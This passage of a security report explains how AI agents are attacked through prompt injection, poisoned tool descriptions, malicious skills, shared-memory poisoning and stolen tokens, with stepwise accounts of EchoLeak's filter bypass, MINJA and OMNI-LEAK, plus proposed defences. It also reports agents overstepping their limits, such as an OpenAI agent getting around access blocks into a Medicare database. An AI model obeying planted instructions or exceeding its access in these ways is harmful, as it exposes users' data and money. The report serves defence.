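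Models have nevertheless improved a great deal since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests. Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Of the cards discussed here, Anthropic's contain the most detailed results on injection, including tests with attackers who adapt. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

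VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which is older than both models, had an attack success rate of 0% in a coding test that also allowed 200 attempts. The test probably became harder, since it seems unlikely that Anthropic's models got worse at resisting attacks and then better again. If so, the 0% from February 2026 is weaker evidence of resistance than the 0.41% from June.

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did better still. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against the model's browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's figures do not separate the model's own resistance from the effect of any added safeguards. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate falls to about zero when Claude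 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines the model's training with injection probes and its automatic mode.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 2% and the scenarios were independent, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successes about 7% of the time. The browser result also applies only to the scenarios and attackers Anthropic used.

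Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But in Anthropic's agent tests, which were run without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared. Resistance to text planted by outsiders therefore doesn't protect an organisation from a dishonest employee who gives the agent orders directly.

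Cheaper models can be more vulnerable to hidden commands. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which is meant for fast, repetitive work. The model largely matched Anthropic's strongest models in resisting adaptive attackers during coding and computer use. However, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical screen. Most of these tests left out Anthropic's production safeguards. Organisations that process thousands of forms a day have reason to choose a cheap model, so they should look for results on the exact model they plan to use.

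The newest figures for Google's current models come from Gray Swan's tracker of AI risks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models were close behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the 2026 contest, so Google has evidently made large improvements, though the two tests are too different to say how large.

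UA.News gives no figure for prompt injection against OpenAI's current models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the more resistant models in the 2026 contest. OpenAI has since replaced both, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

The worst model in the tracker was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%, and models with downloadable weights were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A hospital or government office that runs a downloadable model on its own computers keeps patient or citizen records away from an outside AI company, but it may also get an agent that is much easier to hijack.

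## How attackers use an agent's access: data theft, excess permissions and stolen keys

The damage from a hijacked agent depends on what the agent can read, change and send. In the earlier example, the water company's purchasing agent leaked the rival bids because it could read them and send email. With only one of those abilities, it could not have leaked them, even if the supplier's hidden paragraph had fooled the model.

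Some attackers don't need to fool a model. In August 2025, thieves used a chat agent's digital keys to take data from hundreds of organisations, without giving the agent any instructions.

### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. Untrusted content here means any text or image that an attacker might control.

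Many agents meet all three conditions without anyone planning it. A single email tool can be enough, because the inbox holds both private messages and messages from strangers, and the tool can send email. Users can also create the combination by accident when they give an agent one tool that reads company files and another that opens web pages. Willison worries most about this case, because the company behind each tool can't control which other tools users add.

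The first two conditions are usually hard to remove. A purchasing agent is useless if it can't read bids or suppliers' documents, so the remaining option is to block the routes by which data can leave. Willison has collected dozens of data-theft attacks on AI products and writes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took. Ordinary program code can close a route, so this kind of fix works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Finding every route is hard, since data can leave when a program loads a picture from a web address or when a user clicks a link.

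The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to cancel an appointment or change an order needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can make the change. A hospital that blocked every way for its agents to send data out would protect the confidentiality of its records but not their integrity.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending the employee a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's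 published account.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary business request to a person, for example to gather confidential project files, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't flag it. The message also asks the reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and loads the attacker's email into the context window along with internal documents.
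3. Copilot follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive details and writes them into a web address on the attacker's server, which it includes in its answer as a link. Copilot's output filter should remove outside links, but it recognises only the usual notation, in which the address comes directly after the link's text. The attacker has Copilot use another standard notation, which puts the address at the end of the answer. The data will now leave if the employee clicks the link.
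4. To avoid needing a click, the attacker has Copilot present the address as an image. Office programs load images automatically, so merely displaying the answer would send the request. However, Copilot's interface loads images only from approved sites, and it blocks this one.
5. One of the approved sites is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages. The attacker therefore has Copilot wrap the address in a request to that service. The employee's program contacts Teams, Teams contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the stolen details in the server's log.

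Copilot could not send email by itself. The data left through the program that displayed Copilot's answer, so a security team that reviewed only the assistant's tools could easily have missed this route.

Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question and Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email while answering it. The attacker could not control when that would happen.

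Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026). That paper still records no known attack on a customer. This is fairly good evidence that none happened, since Microsoft runs the service and was well placed to look for traces.

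Aim's researchers demonstrated that EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack, could steal data from an AI product in everyday use, but no criminal is known to have used it. Willison lists similar flaws in more than a dozen earlier products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from such a product.

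Researchers have since found similar ways to steal data through other assistants. ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. An email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research look up sensitive messages and visit a web address with their contents in it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its own computers and network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

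A later demonstration worked without the agent reaching the internet. ChatGPT runs code in containers, sealed-off workspaces that should not be able to communicate with one another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers from different accounts could reach the same internal store of software packages and attach notes to its items. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, left instructions in one of these notes, then used a prompt or shared conversation to make the victim's agent check the store. The agent fetched email data from the victim's Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session, while giving the victim a normal answer. OpenAI has closed this route too. An organisation that blocks its agents' internet access therefore also needs to check which internal services those agents share with anyone else.

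### The confused deputy

The damage can be worse if the agent can approve or change things as well as read them. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, published in May 2026, illustrates this with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organisation wants the agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers without delays, so it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and stop checking what it does.

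An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, for example through a malicious add-on. The tool looked low-risk when the organisation approved it, but the attacker can now use it to exploit the agent's full access. The attacker sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like the water company's agent.

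The attack triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because they accurately show the purchasing agent approving a payment, which is part of its normal work. An investigator would need to know which request led to the approval and where that request came from. If the organisation didn't record this, it may not discover the fraud until a supplier or auditor questions a contract.

Agents often get more access than they need because someone chose a convenient setting. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings, though it only needs to see those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Neither permission causes problems in normal use, so people have little reason to remove it.

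Criminals exploited a similar weakness in 2026, though not in a critical sector. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted tool that helped people regain access to their Instagram accounts by emailing them a password reset link on request. A bug kept the system from properly checking that the email address belonged to the account, so an attacker could name someone else's account, supply a different address and receive the link.

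According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the attacks began on 17 April, Meta discovered them on 31 May, and they affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek points out that the true number could be lower, because some people who reset their passwords and logged in may have been the accounts' real owners.

The Decoder and Meta disagree about what went wrong. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the attack a prompt injection and reports that the attackers got around two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Meta says in its letter that the AI tool worked as intended, that the bug was in separate code, and that two-factor authentication kept the attackers out. If the attackers did get around two-factor authentication, Meta's count may be too low, because it leaves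 out accounts that had it turned on.

Meta's version is probably more reliable on the technical details because it comes from a formal notice to a state official, while The Decoder relied partly on a security website. However, Meta has an obvious reason to blame an ordinary bug. In both versions, strangers could get the tool to reset passwords because the system did not properly confirm that they owned the accounts. The Decoder suggests a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified. A bank or hospital that lets an agent reset customers' or patients' passwords needs a similar check.

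### Stolen keys

An access token is a digital key that lets software act on an account without a password. When a company connects a chat agent to its customer database, someone logs in once and approves the connection, and the database issues a token. The agent then presents the token each time it needs data. Anyone who steals the token can generally do the same. Two-factor authentication usually doesn't help, because the login has already happened. Many systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting key that the software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

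Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens for the customer databases and other systems that its clients had connected to Drift. Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, describes how hackers broke into Salesloft and stole both access and refresh tokens. (UNC6395 is Google's label for the hackers, whom nobody has publicly identified.)

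The hackers used the tokens to open many clients' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, they copied large amounts of data from these accounts and searched it for more keys, including those to Amazon's cloud service and to Snowflake, a data storage company. Staff sometimes paste such keys into customer records or support messages, so one stolen token could give the hackers access to several other systems. On 9 August, they also used Drift tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to the cloud security company Wiz.

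The hackers used stolen Drift tokens and did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked clients to reconnect Drift, but did not mention the theft. Google warned of it six days later. By then, Salesloft and Salesforce had cancelled Drift's tokens for Salesforce accounts. Wiz also advised Drift's clients to replace the keys for every other service connected to Drift.

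A Google analyst said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The figure does not show how many lost data, or how many were banks, hospitals, utilities or public bodies. The hackers used a script to automate the copying, and they seem to have targeted any organisation that had connected Drift to Salesforce, whatever its sector.

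Drift's use of AI mattered little in this attack, because any program that held the same tokens would have been as useful to the thieves. But agents tend to need many connections, since their value comes from working across several systems, and a company that runs agents for hundreds of clients holds keys to systems at all of them. A hospital that secures its own network well can therefore still lose records through the supplier of its chat agent.

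### False identities

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT help desks and other office processes. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported a flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider pose as an employee of a ServiceNow client. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, writes that the outsider needed only the employee's email address, not a password. The outsider could then start a conversation in that employee's name and have ServiceNow's AI agents carry out actions. If the employee was an administrator, the agents would act with an administrator's permissions.

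This attack did not require prompt injection either. The agent could follow its instructions correctly and still cause harm, because the system had misidentified who gave them. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, also classifies the problem as running with unnecessary privileges.

ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted systems on 30 October 2025 and gave the update to clients who run their own. Those clients remained exposed until they installed it. ServiceNow published its advisory in January 2026, when The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. CISA recorded the same on 14 January.

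Banks have nearly the opposite problem, because their customers willingly let agents log in as them. In October 2026, US banks found AI agents inside accounts, using the customers' usernames and passwords. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and others had begun to block them. The brokerage Charles Schwab was stopping attempts by major agents "in the 'tens and twenties' each week". Some agents had reportedly done more than the customers asked.

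A bank official quoted in Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) said that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, or whether a customer authorised what an agent is doing. A shared password makes this hard, because the customer, the customer's agent and a thief can all log in with the same details. Citigroup instead allows read-only access through approved connections, and Schwab is developing a similar connection that would let agents look up balances but not move money.

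### Confirmed attacks on deployed agents

Researchers found EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, the shared package store in ChatGPT and the ServiceNow flaw, none of which has any known victims. Criminals carried out the Drift and Instagram attacks. The Drift theft did not involve prompt injection, and it is doubtful whether the Instagram attack did.

The clearest example of an attacker using prompt injection to steal money involves a cryptocurrency wallet connected to Grok, xAI's AI model, which answers public posts on the social network X. Bankrbot, an automated trading agent, could make transfers from that wallet. On 4 May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok translated the message into English and tagged Bankrbot in its public reply. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and transferred 3 billion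 tokens of a minor cryptocurrency called DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000–200,000.

CryptoSlate's review indicates that the attacker had first expanded the wallet's transfer permissions. The original post no longer exists, so its exact wording is uncertain. Most of the money came back, according to a summary of CryptoSlate's reporting titled *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*.

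Later that month, Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, lost at least $170,000 from 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* reports that Bankr confirmed the loss and promised to repay users in full. The cause is less certain. The most specific explanation, that the attacker exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, came from Bankrbot's own account on X. An agent's explanation of how it failed is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible account without having examined what happened.

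Attackers have also used prompt injection to steal keys. The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort problem reports posted on its public project page. AgentWiki's *Lethal trifecta* describes how someone put instructions in the title of a report, which the agent read. The attack exposed the keys that the developers used to publish Cline, and led to the release of a malicious version. The agent met all three conditions for data theft, since it could read secret keys, process strangers' text and run any command.

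More attempts are likely, because criminals are developing tools for planting instructions that agents will read, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese computing provider, also sent AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agents' operating instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company described this as a measure against abuse and said in December 2026 that it would stop. An agent's owner therefore can't assume that text is safe just because it comes from a well-known supplier.

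Confirmed cases from hospitals, banks and government are harder to find. In the best-known government incident of 2026, the intruder was an agent. In June, an OpenAI agent that was researching health spending got around access blocks and entered a statistics database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to the database. OpenAI said it was running an internal evaluation at the time and had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Nobody had hijacked the agent, and it did not belong to the Australian government.

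SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a review of AI security incidents from the third quarter of 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Its three main cases are OpenAI test agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, malicious software that spread through programmers' tools, and an Anthropic test agent that published a harmful software package. None involves an outsider taking control of an agent at a bank, hospital or public body.

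This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The review highlights the most consequential cases, and a stolen patient file might not be among them. A hospital may also fail to notice that its agent leaked a record, or may report the leak as an ordinary data breach without mentioning the agent. The cryptocurrency thefts were unusually visible because the attackers used public posts and the transfers appeared on a public ledger.

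### Four remedies

Four of the measures that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends apply most directly to these cases: least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, and a permission check at every action. The table gives estimates of what the most useful of the four would have done in each case, based on published accounts of the attacks, not on tests.

| Case | Most useful remedy | Probable effect |
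|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Least privilege | Limited the theft, because Copilot would have had fewer files to leak |
| Purchasing agent (hypothetical) | Permission check at every action | Stopped the payments, if the check covered the requester's rights as well as the agent's |
| Instagram support tool | Permission check at every action | Stopped the attack |
| Salesloft Drift | Short-lived credentials | Limited the theft, if refresh tokens also expired quickly |
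| ServiceNow flaw | Permission check at every action, with proof of identity | Stopped the attack |
| Grok's wallet, 4 May | Least privilege | Stopped the transfer, if only the owner could widen the wallet's rights |

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires, and it works best when the task is narrow. A website's chat agent may need to add a new contact to a customer database, but it rarely needs to copy the whole database, so tighter permissions could have greatly reduced the losses in the Drift theft. They would help less with a general assistant like Copilot, which is meant to answer questions about anything the employee can read. For such an assistant, it may be more useful to restrict which sources it can combine, for example by keeping outsiders' emails out of the context window when it searches internal files. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly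 added options of this kind after EchoLeak, but with these restrictions Copilot may miss something relevant in a customer's email.

Permissions also have to stay narrow. In the first Grok theft, the attacker apparently widened the wallet's permissions before asking for the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and outsiders shouldn't be able to change them either.

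A separate identity gives each agent its own keys, so that it does not borrow a person's login or share one with other agents. The guidance also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that is not on it. Separate identities alone would have stopped few of these attacks, but they make the logs more useful and let an organisation shut off one agent without disrupting anyone else. Drift had its own tokens, so Salesforce and Salesloft could cancel them while employees kept logging in. A bank can't shut off an agent that uses a customer's password without locking out the customer.

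The guidance recommends keys that expire when the job is finished, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful. Shortening the life of access tokens alone would have achieved little against the Drift thieves, who may have reached more than 700 organisations in 11 days. They also had refresh tokens, which they could exchange for new access tokens, and a script can attack many organisations in parallel before the tokens expire.

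Checking an agent's permissions at every action prevents it from relying on an old decision. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over its scheduling component and can then use sensitive account functions, because the original approval still applies. The attacker also reaches nearby agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on each request could have stopped this at the first account. The guidance recommends making permission decisions centrally and requiring fresh proof of identity before any privileged action. The ServiceNow flaw shows why this proof matters, since almost anyone can find out an email address.

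The check also has to cover the requester's permissions. If it covers only the agent's, it will approve whatever a confused deputy does, because the deputy has the access. Checking both would stop a low-level employee from using a powerful agent to alter contracts.

Even this doesn't stop most indirect prompt injection. When the water company's agent emailed the rival bids, it was working for a buyer who was allowed to read the bids and send email, so it would have passed both checks. To block that email, the system would have to take into account that the instruction came from a supplier's document, or that the bids should not go to an outside address. Information-flow control does this by labelling data with its source and sensitivity and blocking actions that break the rules for those labels.

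## How tampered tools, memory and other agents spread an attack

In most of the attacks described so far, the agent read the attacker's text during the task that went wrong. After the water company's purchasing agent finished with the poisoned quotation, its next task could start with a clean context window. To make an attack last longer, an attacker can tamper with something the agent's software loads repeatedly, such as a tool description or a stored memory. An attacker can also use one agent to mislead others that never saw the original text.

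### Instructions inside tool descriptions

An agent's owner rarely writes all of its tools. Many agents load other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside software. The owner connects the agent to an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The server supplies each tool's name and a plain-language description, and the agent's software puts these into the context window so the model can choose between tools.

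The model reads a tool's description as text, so an attacker can put instructions there. Suppose the water company adds a free currency converter whose description includes a rule that the agent must send all bids to an outside address for validation before it drafts an order. The next time a buyer asks for an order, the agent may send the bids using the email tool it already has. It doesn't need to run the converter, so limiting what the converter can access would not prevent this. The buyer may not see the rule, because instructions in a description can be invisible in the user interface but still reach the model (*MCP-38*, 2026).

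*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack with 1,348 cases based on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Each test added a poisoned tool description to the genuine ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool it tried to call. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. No model refused in more than 3% of cases. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are a baseline, and the attack probably succeeds less often against the best current models.

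Wang, Gao and colleagues copied indirect injection attacks from older benchmarks into tool descriptions, and almost none succeeded. The descriptions that worked also told the model when to act and gave a plausible reason, such as a security check before any file operation. A good score on AgentDojo, which plants its attacks in tool outputs, is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a poisoned tool description.

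Attackers can also imitate a tool that people already trust. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a fake document scanner that copies the real one's name and description and claims to come from the same provider. The user sees two identical entries, and either the user or the model may choose the fake. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes fake tools whose descriptions claim that the original is out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the use of similar names "squatting" and warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often than others.

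Checking a tool only at installation misses later changes. In a "rug pull", the attacker publishes a harmless tool, waits for people to approve it and then adds malicious instructions to its description. *MCPXKIT* notes that MCP servers do not monitor descriptions for changes, so the new instructions can go unnoticed until someone discovers the damage.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. OpenClaw, an AI agent with broad access to its owner's computer, gets skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026).

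The skills in this campaign posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, stock-market tools and links to Gmail and Google Calendar. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, to catch people who mistyped that name. Their instructions looked professional but required the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which copies passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and digital keys. Criminals can rent it for $500–1,000 a month.

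By 16 February 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the marketplace had fallen from 12% to about 8%, assuming Koi checked all the new skills. Koi did not count victims, and none of the categories in its original report targeted hospitals or utilities. A hospital employee who connected an infected agent to a work mailbox could still have exposed patients' messages.

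Broader surveys give very different figures. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) used behavioural evidence to confirm that 157 of 98,380 skills (less than 0.2%) were malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that automatic scans flagged 6% of skills on one marketplace and 46.8% on ClawHub. Many of those flags are probably false alarms. When two researchers reviewed 620 suspicious skills by hand for *MalSkills* (2026), they confirmed only 400. The reported share of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on the marketplace and on how much evidence the researchers require.

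*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns that stole passwords and data using methods already common in attacks on ordinary software. A few attacks were specific to agents. For example, two skills came with both instructions that redefined the agent's identity and goals, and a script that rewrote its prompt. The rewritten prompt could continue to influence the agent even after the skill is deleted.

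### What scanning and approved lists leave open

ClawHub responded to the February reports by scanning skills before people could download them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the marketplace until May and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. One hid its harmful instructions in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. In June, the European Union's cybersecurity service CERT-EU described another deceptive OpenClaw skill, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026).

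Another of the five, money-radar, matters more for finance. It offered advice on banks, brokers and money transfers. Each time someone used it, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, then recommend them through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill, so a scan of the skill's files could not show what the agent would later tell customers to buy.

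The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a stricter rule that agents use only approved versions of approved tools, which the organisation regularly rechecks. It also wants tool descriptions to follow a standard format without persuasive language. Restricting agents to an approved version stops a rug pull if their software rejects any description that differs from the approved one. *ETDI* proposes authenticated tool definitions, which would let an agent's software verify who published a tool and detect changes to it. These definitions would also expose most lookalike tools.

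An approved list still depends on how carefully each tool is checked. A signature can prove that a description came from a particular company, but not that the company is honest or that nobody has broken into its systems. It also doesn't cover data that the tool fetches later, as money-radar did. A bank with 20 approved tools can reasonably have someone read every description and investigate every outside connection. An employee who adds skills to a personal agent is unlikely to do either, so the bank also has to keep unapproved agents away from its systems.

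### How ordinary questions can poison a shared memory

Memory lets an agent reuse what it learned in earlier sessions, but it can also preserve an attacker's text long after the original message is gone. Companies already try to exploit this for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 different prompts from 31 real companies, including health and financial services, in links seen over 60 days. The links were attached to buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with a ready-made prompt, which also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The results varied between assistants, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour it had seen earlier.

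Each of those links affected only the person who clicked it. The danger is greater when many users share a memory, because one user may be able to mislead all the others. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can ask the agent questions but can't open or edit its memory.

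The agent in the health-record test answers questions by searching a patient database. It saves each question with its reasoning, and when a new question arrives, it retrieves the four most similar saved records as examples. An attacker who wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data takes the following steps.

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A, but adds a false note that A's data is now stored under patient B, so the agent should look there.
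2. The agent accepts the note. It writes in its reasoning that A's data is under B, looks up B and saves the whole exchange.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent retrieves the earlier exchange as an example, so it tends to repeat the false reasoning even though the note now explains less.
4. The attacker keeps shortening the note until nothing remains but the normal question. The agent still looks up B, and it saves a record in which an innocent question leads to the wrong patient.
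5. Later, a doctor asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the poisoned records because they resemble the doctor's question, follows their reasoning and returns B's data.

The shortening makes the agent more likely to retrieve the question, because a question with a strange note attached would not closely resemble what a doctor types.

Dong and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 with two collections of real intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. With MIMIC-III, they tried to swap patients and succeeded on 57.0% of later questions. With eICU, they tried to replace one medication with another and succeeded 90.0% of the time. Across all their tests, which also covered online shopping and general knowledge, they planted the false reasoning in 98.2% of attempts, and it misled the agent on 76.8% of later questions. The health-record agent answered unrelated questions about as well as before,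 so staff would have had little reason to suspect anything.

These rates depend on all users sharing one memory. Designers may want this, because the answer to one doctor's question can help the next doctor. But the attacker then needs an account on the same system, so in a hospital the attacker is usually a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login. The health-record agent also saved every exchange without having anyone check the answer.

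The memory in the test was also unusually easy to poison, because it started with only four genuine records and the 50 harmless questions other users added were unrelated to the patient or drug under attack. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient swap on GPT-4o mini. The attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but only about 7% when it held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient.

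That is encouraging, but the retest used only one pair of patients and two poisoned questions per attack, compared with the 15 questions Dong and colleagues used. When Sunil and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned questions and let the agent retrieve ten records instead of three, the success rate rose to 38%. A newly admitted patient would also have no genuine records in the memory to outweigh the false ones. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found that large memories and screening weakened MINJA on a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. Their own attack still succeeded up to 90.7% of the time.

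### Provenance and expiry for memories

Two natural defences are to record each memory's provenance (who or what it came from) and to delete memories after a set time. With provenance, the hospital can reuse a record only for the person who created it, or only after a responsible colleague has approved it. It can also remove everything that a stolen account added. However, provenance doesn't establish whether a memory is true. MINJA's false records come from a real account with permission to ask questions, so they would pass a simple check of the source.

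Separate memories for each user would contain the damage better, but users would lose the shared experience that made the memory useful. As Dong and colleagues object, an attacker could still take over a victim's account, but would have to do so for every victim.

Making memory records expire limits how long a poisoned one can mislead people. Dong and colleagues point out that this does little against an attacker who plants the record shortly before the victim asks a question. Expiry also deletes useful memories.

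Sunil and colleagues tested a more elaborate defence that combined expiry with a trust score for each memory, based partly on a language model's judgement. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 records it considered, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 records and gave each a perfect score, but 54 were poisoned. Dong and colleagues found a similar problem when they screened questions for signs of an attack. A detection prompt written for patient swaps caught 131 of 135 attacks on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. A general prompt worked on more agents but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about MIMIC-III.

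A fixed rule would probably work better against a swap of patients than a judgement about trust. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any redirection against a reference database that users can't change. The hospital could go further and have ordinary program code reject a search for any patient the doctor did not name. That would stop this attack whatever the memory contained, but it would not help with false information that no database can check, such as which of two suitable drugs the hospital prefers.

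### How one agent misleads another

Organisations often divide a job between several agents. An orchestrator is an agent that receives the user's request, gives parts of it to specialised agents and combines their answers. It usually has to trust those answers, because checking everything would mean doing the work again. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can also affect the one that trusts it. Bankrbot had this problem when it treated Grok's public reply as an order to transfer money. But Xu and colleagues describe research on risks between agents as still largely exploratory, so there is less evidence on these risks than on attacks on single agents.

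In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small system of this kind to test whether one planted text could compromise all of it. The orchestrator could call on a database agent, which turned questions into database searches, and a notification agent, which sent emails. The database held employee records in two tables. Anyone could search the public table, but only privileged users could have the agent search the private one, which contained Social Security numbers. An attacker without that privilege could not get the numbers by asking for them, however they worded the request, because the database agent had no access to them during the attacker's session.

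The attacker instead wrote instructions into a department name in the public table and waited for a privileged user. When that user asked something harmless, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text. It had the user's access, so it retrieved the Social Security numbers and returned them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passed this on to the notification agent, which sent the email. As with the water company's rival bids, the access controls didn't stop the leak, because the user was allowed to see the data.

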